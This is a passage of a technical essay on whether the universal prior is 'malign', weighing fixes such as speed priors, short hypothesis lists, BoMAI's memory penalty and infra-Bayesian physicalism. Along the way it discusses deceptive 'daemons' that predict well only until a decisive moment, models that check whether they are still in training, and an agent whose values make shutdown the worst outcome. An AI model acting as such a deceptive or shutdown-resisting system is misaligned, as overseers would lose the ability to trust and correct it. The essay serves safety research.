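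He also found a more general obstacle. If we relabel every machine's outputs by a fixed computable rule, the relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did, so we can't use ease of imitation to decide which labelling is right. A relabelling could even swap the true continuation of our camera's data with a false one. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but relabelling turns each such set into another that is just as good. Müller concludes that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity.

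Other proposals avoid his random walk but not the arbitrary choice:

- **Require short interpreters to and from a reference machine.** Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. It might not even exclude dogmatic priors, because for a simple policy such as "do nothing" the interpreters can be short in both directions.
- **Average over all universal machines.** Young proves that this gives the same class of priors as choosing a single machine, so the weights in the average become the new arbitrary choice.
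- **Agree on a machine by convention.** *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a minimal shared machine, with each person's background knowledge stored separately. This makes people's assumptions easier to see. It would also remove the anthropic update if predictors in every world chose the same machine, but we can only make agreements with people in ours.
- **Trust only predictions that hold on every machine.** *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach. One such prediction is that after enough 1s, the next bit will probably be a 1. But for any fixed amount of data, some machine disagrees, so the rule gives no forecast at a decisive moment.

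Even an ideal choice of machine would meet only some of the four criteria. The prior would be reliable in computable worlds. If the honest hypothesis had a large enough lead on that machine, manipulators would have no significant weight, and more computing power wouldn't change this. But nobody has shown that any machine gives the honest hypothesis such a lead, and the exact prior would still be impossible to compute.

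### Drawing the machine from history

Xu considers making the choice of universal machine unpredictable by having users let very precise historical data determine which machine defines their prior. To identify the machine, manipulators would have to simulate that history in detail. If they lacked the computing power to do so, no civilisation could concentrate on predictors whose machine happens to favour it, and the anthropic update would disappear. Xu estimates that this would reduce the manipulators' advantage by 20 to 30 bits.

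That would erase a 20-bit lead but not one of several hundred bits. Every machine the users might draw will give some universes short descriptions.

Xu notes that the proposal assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may be false in universes with vast computing power. It also assumes that manipulators in different universes can't coordinate. If they can, civilisations that different machines favour could all agree to imitate the same data streams, and whichever one the draw favoured would act for the whole group.

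Manipulators already need an almost exact simulation of our world to match the predictor's data, and a simulation that accurate would probably contain the historical data too. The random choice therefore adds little protection against the most dangerous manipulators.

The proposal keeps the guarantee of reliability, although the size of the error bound depends on which machine is drawn. It reduces the manipulators' weight but doesn't ensure that the remaining weight is too small to matter. The protection depends on the manipulators' resources, so giving the predictor more computing power wouldn't obviously weaken it, but nobody can measure those resources. The resulting prior is no easier to compute than any other universal prior.

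### A short list of hypotheses

The alternative is to give up universality. A designer could write down a thousand models of, say, the weather, check that none contains anything like a civilisation, and give each the same weight. Manipulators would then have no weight. The designer could compute the forecasts, and the usual proof shows that their total loss would exceed the best listed model's by at most ten bits.

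The best model on the list may still be bad, because the designer has given up realizability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% each day, independently, and the list has only two models, which put the chance at 50% and 90%. The 50% model loses one bit a day on average, and the 90% model loses about 1.10. After a thousand days, the predictor will typically favour the 50% model by about 100 bits. It will then be practically certain of a wrong model, and more data will typically increase its confidence.

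Every computable prior makes assumptions that fail in some worlds, as Sterkenburg stresses. A short list at least makes its assumptions explicit, and for a narrow task with plenty of past data, users can check whether they have held so far. Users can't make this check for the unprecedented decisions on which manipulators are hypothesized to act.

In a discussion under Xu's essay, Christiano raised a different objection to removing malign hypotheses. He argued that a predictor whose best hypothesis contains reasoners much smarter than itself is already using its resources badly, and that deleting the hypothesis leaves it even less capable. Kosoy replied that a predictor could infer what such reasoners would do without running them, so their presence needn't mean that it is wasting resources. Even if she is right, a short list of hypotheses still limits a predictor, since one restricted to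 a thousand weather models can't use better explanations outside that list.

A short list of models does well on three of the four criteria but not on reliability. It excludes manipulators at every decisive moment, stays safe when the same models run on faster computers, and can be used today for the questions it covers. These advantages last only while the list stays narrow. If the designer adds one model that can run arbitrary programs, every hypothesis in the universal prior returns, with its weight merely multiplied by the new model's fixed share.

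## Penalising slow or memory-hungry hypotheses

The universal prior ignores running time. Manipulators depend on this, because their program has to simulate a whole universe for a very long time before it outputs one useful bit. A prior that penalises computation would give such a program less weight without excluding it. It could also cover far more worlds than a thousand weather models do.

### Speed priors

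In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives little weight to data that takes a long time to compute. He defined it with a procedure called FAST, which in phase i runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 5-bit program gets 32,768 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. Each time a program prints a string x within its allotted steps, the program adds 2^(−i) × 2^(−length) to the prior probability of x. A slow program first prints x in a late phase, when 2^(−i) is tiny, so it adds little to that probability.

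Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this comes to

Σ 2^(−2 × length of p) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. They also propose a variant that counts length only once:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x).

Under the variant, a program's penalty in bits is its length plus log₂ of its running time, so doubling the running time adds as much to the penalty as one more bit of code. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

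In the earlier worked example, the honest hypothesis needed 1,500 bits and the manipulators' hypothesis needed 1,480. Suppose the honest program takes T steps to print the data so far and the manipulators' program takes R times as many. With the time penalty added, their totals become 1,500 + log₂ T and 1,480 + log₂ T + log₂ R. Both totals include log₂ T, so the penalty changes the comparison only through R.

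| R, the manipulators' running time relative to the honest program's | Extra cost (bits) | Who leads |
|---|---:|---|
| The same | 0 | Manipulators, by 20 bits |
| A thousand times | 10 | Manipulators, by 10 bits |
| A million times | 20 | Neither |
| A trillion times | 40 | Honest, by 20 bits |
| 10^30 times | 100 | Honest, by 80 bits |

Schmidhuber's original version counts length twice, so the manipulators start with a 40-bit advantage, and R must reach about a trillion to cancel it.

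Nobody knows R. If the manipulators simulate our whole universe exactly, R is at least the number of elementary events in their universe needed to compute one event in ours. For any computer made of atoms, that number is probably far above a million. Running a trillion such simulations to completion would add another 40 bits.

But the manipulators may not need to simulate everything. In the example they share our physics, so the honest program also has to run an enormous universe, including every galaxy that never affects the camera. If the manipulators' universe is about as big and old as ours, and they simulate only the Earth, R could be close to 1. The penalty would then barely reduce their lead, provided that their shortcuts lost almost no accuracy. If their reading rule took 100 bits, their lead would be 350 bits, and R would have to be about 10^105 to cancel it.

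### What the bounds guarantee

In a world without chance, if a program p prints the true sequence, the variant's S(x) is at least 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x). The predictor's total log loss is therefore at most p's length plus log₂ of its running time. For example, suppose p is 1,000 bits long and needs n³ steps to print n bits. The total loss is then at most about 1,090 bits after a billion observations and about 1,120 after a trillion. The universal prior's bound would stay at 1,000 bits, so the penalty loosens the bound by an amount that grows slowly with the number of observations.

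Filan and colleagues extend this to worlds with chance in them. They assume that some method can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. If each prediction costs between 0 and 1, the predictor's expected loss after n predictions exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most

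2D + 2√(L × D),

where L is the informed person's expected loss and D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. In a world without chance L is zero, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically.

For Schmidhuber's version they prove only the deterministic case, and they suspect the general result is false. The problem is that this version penalises a program's length twice. In a world of coin flips, a program has to contain the outcome of every flip to print the data, so doubling the penalty for each outcome makes the error bound grow as fast as the data.

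Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but the known methods for approximating them are slow. They take exponential time in the worst case for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. A version of Putnam's argument shows that neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation with a small enough relative error. If one existed, a sequence built to defeat it could be computed in polynomial time, yet the predictor should make few errors on such a sequence. Schmidhuber's prior is faster on easy data, since prediction takes polynomial time when the sequence can be computed in polynomial time.

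### Our own physics is slow

The penalty applies to the honest hypothesis too. As a very rough estimate, suppose the honest program divides the observable universe into the smallest units of space and time that physicists normally consider, and updates each unit once. That takes about 10^246 steps, which adds a penalty of around 800 bits and raises the honest hypothesis's total in the example from 1,500 bits to 2,300.

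A shortcut might be a 2,000-bit program that models cameras and weather in detail but not particle physics, and that prints our data in 10^24 steps. Its total penalty is about 2,080 bits, so it starts 220 bits ahead of the honest hypothesis. If the honest hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and the shortcut gives each correct bit a probability of 99.9%, that lead lasts for about 150,000 observations. An imperfect shortcut keeps losing bits, whereas the honest hypothesis incurs most of its time penalty only once.

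Quantum physics makes the penalty on the honest hypothesis much larger. The known general methods for exactly simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A penalty based on the logarithm of that time therefore grows in proportion to the number of particles, and could reach something like 10^19 bits for a single large grain of sand. That is about a thousand times Steiner's figure for a lifetime of sensory data, so no realistic amount of evidence would outweigh the penalty, and shortcuts would always remain more probable.

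That isn't necessarily bad, since nearly all of science outside fundamental physics consists of shortcuts. But the polynomial-time bound now guarantees only that predictions will be nearly as good as those of the best fast program, not that they will approach those of the honest hypothesis. And a fast program could still reason about manipulators without simulating their universe.

### Cutting off length and time

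A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a simpler design, which gives equal weight to every program of N bits and discards any that run for more than T steps. It has nearly the same error bound as the universal prior, but only relative to programs within these limits. Suppose an efficient predictor has a description of K bits, with K below N. A fraction 2^(−K) of all N-bit strings begin with that description, so the efficient predictor holds at least 2^(−K) of the weight. The design's total excess loss relative to the efficient predictor is therefore at most K bits. As with the universal prior, changing the universal machine makes only a limited difference.

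This predictor is computable but impractical, because if N is 1,000, there are about 10^301 programs to run. Filan and colleagues describe a related method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose the limits beforehand, and the guarantee covers only worlds simple enough to fit within them. The speed-prior variant doesn't require the user to choose limits.

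Another commenter objected that a time limit will usually rule out our own universe, because physics takes so much computation to simulate. The surviving programs would be whatever a brute-force search found to work, rather than hypotheses about the world in the scientific sense, and the best of them might be a more efficient learning algorithm with its own prior. The first commenter was happy with this because they only wanted a computable predictor that works well.

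The first commenter argued that a general learner running some program is almost never the shortest way to run that program, so the program itself should get more weight. The critic answered that a moderately complicated world can easily have a longer description than a learner does. For example, a 500-bit learner that works out the world from the data could get more weight than a 5,000-bit program that already contains the answer, if the learner loses fewer than 4,500 bits while it is learning. The critic has the stronger argument, at least for complicated worlds. Whether the error bound then excludes a learner with its own goals is a separate question of verification.

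A time limit T also works against manipulators only if it falls between the honest program's running time and theirs. If R is close to 1, almost no such T exists. If T is far below both running times, it keeps manipulators' universes out, but a designer with faster computers will be tempted to raise it.

### The smallest circuit for a task

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, worries that the chosen algorithm could contain a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because doing so serves its own goals. He is fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's prior, and attributes this to the prior's unlimited computation. He suspects that they would not appear if we selected only for computational efficiency.

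To make this precise, he asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates without loops, so its number of gates measures the work it does on each input.

Christiano's intuition is that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't contain a daemon. If a daemon uses gates to work out whether it should predict well, and always concludes that it should, we could delete that reasoning and wire in the answer "yes". This would leave only the part that makes the predictions, which is a smaller circuit and could never switch to predicting badly.

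Turning this into a proof is hard, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. A daemon might also scramble its workings cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

One reader offered a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict what Paul will answer after thinking for n steps, where n can be anything up to 100. The obvious circuit simulates 100 steps of Paul's thinking and uses extra gates to select his answer after step n. A slightly smaller circuit leaves out those gates and always reports his answer after step 100. It is still correct on every training input if Paul has decided not to change his answer after step n whenever the input might be used for training. On other inputs, he can use the remaining steps however he likes.

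This example puts an agent into the task itself, but Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives an argument that doesn't need one. For a large family of tasks, such as thousands of different games, storing a separate strategy for each game might take more gates than a circuit that reads the rules and searches for a good strategy. If so, the smallest circuit for the whole family is one that searches. It picks strategies because they score well, and for some game it may pick a deceptive one, which performs well for now in pursuit of a different goal. Hubinger uses such a case to construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

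The argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it is less specific than it looks. Readers noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so it would work equally well for any other property that the circuit's strategies might have. The proof also doesn't depend on the claim that the circuit searches. It requires only one task on which the circuit produces a deceptive strategy, and searching is a reason to expect that such a task exists. Critics also doubt that search is the most efficient way to perform the tasks that people train AI systems on.

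Even if Hubinger is right, the preference for small circuits may not cause the deception. The circuit's inner search selected the deceptive strategy by its score. If that search also favoured strategies that need little computation, Christiano's intuition might apply there. Nobody has shown that it does, and a designer can't easily control how the inner search selects strategies.

### Charging for both speed and length

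Christiano thinks the circuit question matters mostly as practice, because realistic learning methods strongly favour simple solutions as well as fast ones. In 2022 some AI safety researchers argued for penalising both long running times and long descriptions. They hoped that the time penalty would disfavour deceptive models, which have to spend time working out whether they are still in training, and that the length penalty would prevent the worst results of selecting for speed alone.

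A program that plays board games shows how penalties on running time and program length interact. Penalising only time favours a gigantic table of stored answers, because looking up a move is faster than working it out, while penalising only length favours a short program that searches every possible continuation. With both penalties, the best program would probably store the most common endgames and calculate the rest. A program that had to play many different games should learn this general pattern and adapt it to each game, so some search or learning would remain.

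The speed priors already combine the two penalties, but their penalty for time is too small to achieve what these researchers want. A deceptive program that spends 1% of its running time checking whether it is in training incurs an extra penalty of log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits, which it could make up for by being one bit shorter. A penalty proportional to running time, instead of its logarithm, would count heavily against such a program, but it would also leave the honest hypothesis with practically no weight.

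### Limiting memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalise hypotheses for memory use instead of running time. Their idealised agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only.

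The operator can't act in the outside world until the episode is over and its rewards are final, so BoMAI gains nothing by manipulating the operator into acting for it there. But BoMAI has to learn this from experience, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, two models fit that experience perfectly. In one, its reward is whatever the operator enters. In the other, its reward is whatever number ends up in the memory, which somebody outside could later alter. As with the honest hypothesis and the manipulators, which model BoMAI favours depends on the prior.

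Each of BoMAI's models is a Turing machine with two working tapes. During an episode, the machine can change only a short tape of ℓ cells. Between episodes it can also use an unlimited tape, but it can't print anything. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1,

times a factor that depends on the machine. If β is 0.01, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 10^20. The true model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and catch up afterwards, because no information leaves the room until the door opens. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events on the short tape, which should take more cells.

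A machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell of memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, therefore charge for both. If a machine has S states, and N(S) is the number of machines with that many, its models get a weight proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² × N(S)).

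In the safety theorem, a model is benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that the episode's actions can't influence through the outside world. The key assumption is that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory than the true model.

The proof starts from the result that BoMAI's favoured model eventually becomes as accurate as we like. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. If β is small enough, models that need more memory than the true model probably stop being favoured at some point, because their combined weight starts at less than 1/c of the true model's, and the chance that this ratio ever grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c. So as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

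A small β heavily penalises the true model if that model needs a lot of memory. If it needs a million cells and β is 0.01, it starts 6.6 million bits behind a model that needs no memory, leaving aside the machine factor. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults while learning, as long as the true model has some positive weight. But this could take a very long time, particularly since the true model has to represent a person.

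The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. It comes from ten simple control problems on a public leaderboard. For each problem, the paper took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Problems with more variables mostly needed wider networks: one with 3 variables needed a width of 8, while two with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. The paper presents this evidence as preliminary. It shows that larger systems tend to take more memory, but the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room plus something else. The paper suggests testing that comparison next.

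If the assumption is false, the proof fails, and the penalty may favour the wrong model. Suppose an accurate model that isn't benign needs ten fewer memory cells than the true model. With β at 0.01, the memory penalty favours the non-benign model by a factor of 10^20, and a smaller β increases that factor.

Manipulators might be able to build such a model. The prior doesn't penalise the time or memory a machine uses between episodes, and both are unlimited. A civilisation inside the machine could compress its simulation of the room between episodes, dropping details that hardly affect the predictions, and load the result onto the short tape before the next episode. The compressed simulation could take less memory than a perfectly accurate model and still let the civilisation control the predicted rewards. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but the assumption has to rule it out.

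Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before BoMAI's models become benign for good. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn, perhaps while the mentor is in charge, that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but it is less reassuring about manipulators, who may understand the outside world from the first episode and can wait to act until a decisive moment before the guarantee takes effect.

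## Describing a world that contains the predictor

Penalties on time and memory change which hypotheses have the most weight, but every hypothesis still treats the predictor's observations as data that a rule reads out of a world from outside. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks this is where the danger comes from. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that manipulators threaten any predictor that meets three conditions:

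- It prefers simple hypotheses.
- It is Cartesian, so its hypotheses leave out the fact that it is a physical part of the world.
- It can reason well enough to work out which civilisations would simulate it and what they would want.

She illustrates this with a story about a being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not someone or something else. The simplest explanation it finds is that somebody is simulating it on purpose, so it starts to work out what the simulators want.

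In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) trace this kind of conclusion to the information needed to locate the predictor in the world. They expect this information to take more bits than the laws of physics, contrary to Hutter's rough estimates.

Under the honest hypothesis, it is a coincidence that the predictor is a particular robot and not a clump of dust, so the hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the robot. The manipulators' hypothesis saves many of those bits, because the manipulators chose the robot on purpose. Kosoy points out in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that saving 100 bits multiplies the relative weight of the manipulators' hypothesis by 2^100, or about 10^30.

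The same fault causes trouble even without manipulators. Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel turns black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description, so a Cartesian predictor gives noticeable weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever they all turn black. A physicist would dismiss this, because a law of physics that mentioned one particular camera would be extremely complicated.

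Xu instead blames the universal prior's "unintuitive notion of simplicity", which ignores running time and allows strange detours like those in python^10. If he is right, a penalty on running time or a better programming language might solve the problem. Neither would help much if Kosoy is right, and practical predictors that prefer simple hypotheses would have the same problem.

Her diagnosis fits the earlier worked example better. The manipulators in that example had the same laws of physics as the honest hypothesis and could have had a similar running time. Their lead came entirely from the 70 bits they saved on reading the data. But when the manipulators' universe has much shorter laws than ours, they also gain from that difference, and a repair that only removes locating information would leave that gain in place.

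### Surprised to be in a robot

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth writes that Solomonoff induction would assign a low probability to "running inside of a robot". He thinks this is justified in one sense, because no robot we could build would run Solomonoff induction exactly. He doesn't know whether the argument for malignity applies to the approximations that a real robot would use.

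He also gives a reason to think that the honest hypothesis loses only a limited number of bits in this way. By assumption, the manipulators' universe has short laws that fill it with intelligent life. A program that contains those laws can therefore describe intelligence briefly, and the honest hypothesis could use that description to pick out a reasoner in our world. The honest hypothesis would need bits to specify the manipulators' laws, but the manipulators' hypothesis needs those bits too.

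This is a good argument against an enormous lead but is less useful against one of 20 or 50 bits, because recognising intelligence in one universe from examples in another also takes code, and nobody has estimated how much.

### Accepting the coincidence

Some people accept locating information and its consequences. Their view, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), goes back to Wei Dai, who has since rejected it. UDASSA applies the universal prior to the question of who you are. Each observer-moment (one observer's experience at one time) gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length of its description. That description normally includes both a world and a rule for finding the experience in it.

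The view gives definite probabilities even in an infinite universe, where people can't all be given an equal share. But it gives some people more weight than others for reasons that seem irrelevant. Suppose a million people wake up in identical rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and their descriptions differ only in the room number, written in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 1,000,000 takes twenty, so the person in room 1 has 2^19, or about half a million, times as much weight as the person in room 1,000,000.

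If we count only these digits, rooms 1 to 1,023 hold slightly more than half of the total weight. Each person should therefore accept an even-odds bet that they are in one of those rooms, but if everyone accepts, about 99.9% of them lose.

Someone who accepts UDASSA can't dismiss the manipulators' lead as an error. Under UDASSA, a person is more likely to be in a simulation if the simulators put that person's experiences where a short rule can locate them. A UDASSA supporter would have to show that the lead is small, or rely on the stakes being much higher outside the simulation. Nobody knows which rules for locating an experience are the shortest, so it is also hard to work out what UDASSA implies in any real case.

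### Worlds too large to describe

Kosoy and Appel want to eliminate locating information by letting each hypothesis describe a world that contains the predictor. But the predictor is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it, so realizability fails.

Ordinary updating can go badly wrong when this happens, even on the parts of the world that some hypothesis describes correctly. In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits of a stream follow a simple pattern, but no hypothesis is right about the odd-numbered ones. Suppose, for illustration, that every even bit is a 1, every odd bit is a 0, and the predictor has two hypotheses.

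| | Chance that an even bit is 1 | Chance that an odd bit is 0 | Loss per pair of bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First hypothesis | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Second hypothesis | 90% | 60% | 0.89 |

After a thousand pairs, the predictor favours the second hypothesis by about 111 bits, although the first was exactly right about the even bits.

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel build on, replaces the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a set of distributions. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is a 1, and the odd bits could be anything" is the set of all distributions that fit this description. For each action, the agent finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then picks the action for which this worst case is lowest. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than that worst case.

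Averaging over the set would produce a single distribution again and lose this guarantee. The guarantee can still be weak, because a very large set may contain a terrible worst case for every action.

### Finding a program in a world

A physicalist hypothesis describes both the physical history of the world and the outputs of programs. It can describe the history in any terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields. Let Γ be the set of all possible ways to assign an output to each program on a finite list, and let Φ be the set of possible physical histories. A hypothesis is then a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ.

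The two kinds of facts can be linked. For example, if a computer is running a program and will display the result, the number on the screen depends on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel use such links to define which programs a world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world's physical history would be different had the program's output been different.

The bridge transform makes this precise by adding a third item, α, to each pair. α is the set of members of Γ that the physical history leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every member of α gives the answer 63, the world has computed 7 × 9 somewhere, perhaps on a calculator or by arranging objects in a grid. If some members give 16 and others give 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer.

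A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of a hypothesis if it passes two tests:

1. In every triple with positive probability, y is a member of α.
2. Take any rule s that replaces each y with some member s(y) of Γ. Apply the rule, delete every triple in which s(y) isn't in α, and then ignore α. The remaining probabilities over pairs must belong to the original hypothesis.

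The second test allows any change to the outputs of programs that agrees with everything the physical history reveals. Deleting triples can leave the total probability below one, so the formal theory uses sets that include such incomplete distributions.

An agent can use the transform to find itself without a separate rule for reading a camera. Its source code is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent asks whether the physical world would depend on which hand its code raises when given a red room as input. If so, the world runs the agent's code on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room.

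### One program and a lamp

In the simplest case, one program has two possible outputs, 0 and 1. For example, the program could be the agent's code with a red room as its input. A hypothesis could then give a lamp a 90% chance of being on if the output is 1 and a 20% chance if it is 0.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability the transform allows for the world not running the program is

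1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical histories. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here d is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the world runs the program with a probability of at least 70%.

To see why, suppose the lamp ignores the program 30% of the time, and is then on with probability 2/3. The other 70% of the time, it is on if the output is 1 and off if the output is 0. The lamp's chance of being on is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 = 0.9 for an output of 1, and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for an output of 0. These probabilities match the hypothesis, which would be impossible if the lamp ignored the program more than 30% of the time.

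In a world of drifting dust, the physical history would be the same whatever the agent's code returned, so the distance is zero and the agent has no reason to expect to see anything under this hypothesis. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a world that doesn't contain it. A physicalist agent doesn't need the many bits of locating information that a Cartesian predictor would need to separate the robot from the dust.

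The transform requires each hypothesis to be a set of distributions. If a hypothesis is a single distribution, practically every program counts as running. To ask whether a world runs a program, the agent must leave the program's output open rather than settle on a probability for it.

### The manipulators' remaining lead

In the earlier worked example, 500 of the honest hypothesis's 1,500 bits went to reading the data, and 470 of the manipulators' 1,480 bits went to reading the data and picking our stream. If the agent finds itself by looking for its own code, neither hypothesis needs those bits. The totals become 1,000 bits for the honest hypothesis and 1,010 for the manipulators, so the honest hypothesis is favored by about a thousand to one.

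These totals are only an illustration, because nobody has defined a counterpart of the universal prior for physicalist hypotheses. They also depend on the manipulators having the same physics as us. If their laws and starting conditions took 100 fewer bits to describe than ours, the malign hypothesis would be 90 bits shorter than the true one. Kosoy and Appel claim only that malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Even this claim seems to require that the manipulators' universe isn't much simpler than ours.

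Physicalism also makes manipulation harder. In Christiano's argument, a civilisation only has to write out the predictor's data, but a simulation matters to a physicalist agent only if it runs the agent's own code on that data.

The simulators may also have to run the code on the agent's whole history. In a definition they call tentative, Kosoy and Appel have the agent take responsibility for its action in a situation only if the world also ran its code on every earlier step it remembers. Otherwise, the agent could never trust its memory, because somebody might have started a copy of it with false memories. Under this definition, an action in a simulation that began in the middle of a crisis would not count as the agent's own decision.

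Simulators also gain nothing by running many identical copies of a physicalist agent. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it's unclear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. A physicalist agent considers only whether the world runs its code on a given input. If the millions of simulations that Matolcsi's oracle considered were identical and all in one world, a physicalist oracle would treat them as one.

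A Cartesian predictor could in principle learn to reason like this, but a hypothesis of this kind has to include the predictor's own source code. The exact universal predictor has no finite source code, and a computable one may have code so long that the hypothesis gets little weight. Kosoy suggests that if the predictor can use a computer that runs a short version of its code, the hypothesis might be able to refer to that instead, but she isn't sure how much this would help.

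### Why more computation can never be bad

The bridge transform can show that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because any description of the world might leave out some finer structure. For example, something smaller than quantum fields might be running programs that the description misses.

An infra-Bayesian agent judges its actions by the worst case. If it wants a program not to run, the worst case is that the program is running, whatever the agent does. Such a preference can never affect its choices, so Kosoy and Appel require the agent's losses to obey a monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations must never increase the loss.

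For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, the principle requires that seeing neither is the worst outcome and seeing both is the best, with ties allowed. Death is therefore always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, which is worrying in an AI that people may need to shut down. An agent also can't prefer that a simulation of someone suffering doesn't run. It would ignore a manipulator who threatened to create suffering copies of it, but it would also see nothing wrong with creating such copies.

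Kosoy and Appel's own loss function for a selfish agent has another weakness. When the agent has several copies with different experiences, the best-off copy determines the loss. A simulator who could give one copy a perfect life in return for obedience would therefore seem to have strong influence over the agent.

They suggest four responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, so the theory needs to cover agents that believe they have a special place in a physical world.
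- The formalism is wrong and needs changing.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so someone who seems to prefer death may really expect some kind of afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

None of these is very satisfying. The third explains away preferences that many people sincerely hold, and the fourth would commit an AI to values that hardly anyone shares. Kosoy and Appel argue that monotonicity might do little harm in practice, because an AI would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. They also warn that it may cause other problems they have overlooked.

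### The non-monotonic version

In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* took the second approach and changed the transform. When the physical evidence leaves open whether a program is running, the original transform allows both possibilities. The new "conservative" version keeps only the cases with the largest α, where the world runs as little as the hypothesis permits. It then adds whatever is needed to make the result a consistent set. In the lamp example, the probability that the world isn't running the program becomes exactly 30%, where before 30% was only the upper limit.

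An agent can now conclude that a program isn't running, so it can also prefer that the program not run. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy. The post proves that the new transform always gives a consistent result and that applying it a second time changes nothing.

But the conservative transform loses a useful property of the original, which always produced a more specific result from a more specific hypothesis. Suppose there is one program, which might output 1 or 2, and only one possible physical history. If the hypothesis leaves the output completely open, the conservative transform implies that nothing physical depends on the program. If a narrower hypothesis fixes the output at 1, the transform implies that the world does run the program, so narrowing the hypothesis has added a possibility that the first result ruled out.

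Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar change in 2021. They called it a "cheap" way to escape monotonicity and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has shown whether it does, because neither version has a theory of learning. The 2025 post calls the lack of such a theory the biggest remaining gap.

### What the theorems cover

The proved results mostly show that the definitions behave sensibly. For finite sets, Kosoy and Appel prove that the original transform always exists and doesn't change what the hypothesis implies about physics and program outputs. They also prove that in ordinary Cartesian problems, where nobody simulates the agent in situations it never faces, a physicalist agent assigns each policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent. Another post, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, applies the transform to quantum physics but calls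 the framework "somewhat tentative".

No theorem yet limits how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns, as the bound of K bits does for the universal prior. Kosoy expects to prove that if the agent can find out which world it is in by an experiment with almost no loss, it will do about as well as if it had known from the start. This guarantee would be modest, because manipulators would try to make their simulation pass every experiment until the decisive moment.

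Kosoy's most relevant conjecture is that physicalist agents in the same universe would reach the same conclusions. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same prior, and who know each other's current probabilities, can't go on disagreeing. Cartesian predictors don't really share a prior, because each one describes the world from its own position. Kosoy thinks this is how a predictor can become convinced that it is in a simulation while its users, looking at the same world, have no reason to agree. A proof of her conjecture would rule out such disagreements, but she hasn't published one.

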